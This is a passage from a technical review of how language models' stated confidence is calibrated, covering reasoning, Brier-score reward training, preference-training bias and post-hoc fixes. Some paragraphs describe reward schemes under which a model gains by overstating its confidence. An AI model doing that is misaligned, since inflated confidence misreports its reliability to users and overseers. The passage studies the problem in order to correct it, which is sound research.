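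The model remained overconfident. With longer reasoning, it stated an average confidence of about 95% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones. It got 63% of answers right, so its overall average confidence of about 89% was 26 points too high. Reasoning improved the model's resolution much more than its calibration.

Podolak and Verma also gave the written reasoning to a second model, which estimated a similar confidence from the text alone. They conclude that the first model had no hidden estimate of its own reliability and could only summarize the alternatives it had written down. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the first model might have had some of the information in the text before writing it. Kadavath and colleagues had trained a model to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly, and it did this well on familiar kinds of questions. A model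 may therefore have useful information about its own reliability and still be bad at expressing it as a number.

Reasoning can also reduce calibration error by raising accuracy while confidence stays about the same. Before preference training, Leng and colleagues' Llama 3 8B got 12% of grade-school math problems right when it answered directly and 55% when it worked step by step. Its calibration error fell from 0.861 to 0.437. The figures imply an average stated confidence of about 98% in both cases.

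In other tests, reasoning helped little or made confidence less accurate. Tian and colleagues found no general benefit from telling chat models to reason before they stated their confidence. ChatGPT's error on trivia was 0.110 when it reasoned first and 0.068 when it gave an answer and a confidence together without reasoning. Those models had no special training in reasoning, which may have affected the results. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling and found that reasoning made finished models underconfident on grade-school math and overconfident on competition-level problems.

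On Michael and colleagues' lifespan test, reasoning models' stated confidence was much better calibrated than chat models', but that comparison was between different models. Podolak and Verma's experiment is better evidence about reasoning itself because it changed only the length of the reasoning. However, it can't show how training a model to reason affects its confidence, because all its results come from a model that already had this training.

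### Training that scores the confidence

Developers can also train a model directly to state accurate probabilities. Ulmer and colleagues trace this approach to work by Lin and colleagues in 2022, who asked a model for percentages and then used further training to calibrate them. Newer methods add a confidence score to right-or-wrong grading. The simplest version subtracts the Brier penalty for the stated confidence from the usual reward of 1 or 0. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is

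q − [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)] = q² − (p − q)².

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence equals its answer's chance of being right. It also rises with that chance, so the model still gains from finding a better answer. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%.

The reward needs the point for a right answer because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

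Damani and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, called RLCR, in 2025. *CALIBER* (2026) extends the idea by having a model state its confidence both before and after reasoning. The model hasn't written a solution when it gives the first number, so training compares that number with the success rate over several attempts. If three of eight are right, the target is 37.5%. Training compares the second number with whether that particular attempt was right.

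Leng and colleagues instead corrected the bias in preference training. One of their methods retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other removes the confidence rating, scores the answer alone, and then adjusts the score:

reward = r + 2(r − average)(s − 0.5),

where r is the answer's score and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average score is 1, an answer that scores 3 earns 5 with full confidence and 1 with none. An answer that scores −1 earns −3 with full confidence and 1 with none.

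This removes the reward for being sure of a bad answer, but it doesn't reward honest probabilities as the Brier score does. When a model's expected score is above average, it maximizes its reward by stating 100%, even if the answer could well be wrong. In practice, training didn't push the model nearly that far. On the common-sense questions, the calibration error was 0.046, compared with 0.222 for training with the biased rewards. But the confidence ratings separated right from wrong answers no better than before preference training, so the method improved calibration without improving resolution. On math problems that the model had to answer directly, the calibration error was still 0.80.

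### Gains on unfamiliar tasks

A model that learns to lower its confidence on one kind of question may be badly calibrated on another. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model on trivia to predict whether it knew an answer. On mathematics, code and story completion, its predictions still helped separate the questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated.

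Yaldiz and colleagues had more success with token probabilities. They trained models on 500 common-sense questions or 500 examples of content moderation, using either the correct answers or right-or-wrong grading. They then tested each model on its own task and on a related one. The calibration errors for Qwen3 8B were:

| Test | Before | Trained on correct answers | Trained by grading |
|---|---|---|---|
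| Common sense (familiar) | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.148 |
| Science questions (unfamiliar) | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.049 |
| Content moderation (familiar) | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.107 |
| Safe and unsafe requests (unfamiliar) | 0.155 | 0.068 | 0.135 |

Training on correct answers uses the same penalty as predicting text, which rewards calibrated probabilities. It also reduced calibration error on the unfamiliar tests, although those were quite similar to the training tasks. Across all the models and tests, its answers were about 3 points less accurate than those from grading. Some of the difference in calibration may come from how the models answered, since those trained on correct answers chose an option directly, while those trained by grading reasoned first. The researchers' own method keeps the reasoning but adjusts the probability of the final choice during training, which lowered calibration error by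 up to 9 points at about the same accuracy.

Other fixes leave the trained model unchanged. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it, and then asking the model for a confidence rating. This removed the extra confidence models had in their own answers and lowered the stated error by an average of 18 points.

Tan and colleagues gave the finished model's answer to the base model and used the base model's average token probability for that answer as the confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, this reduced the calibration error from 0.173 to 0.031. On a harder set of questions, the error fell only from 0.453 to 0.246, so calibration in base models also has limits, at least when they score another model's answers.

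Training a simple linear formula to convert the finished model's internal activity into the base model's gave nearly the same benefit. This suggests that much of the information behind the base model's calibration survives post-training. The formula worked about as well on new question sets as on the set its training questions came from, whereas a temperature adjustment fitted to one set had an error about 9 points higher on others. But the method needs access to both models' internal activity, which companies rarely provide for closed models.

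*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* says that developers generally don't measure calibration when they train and compare models, and argues that standard training will keep making calibration worse until they do.
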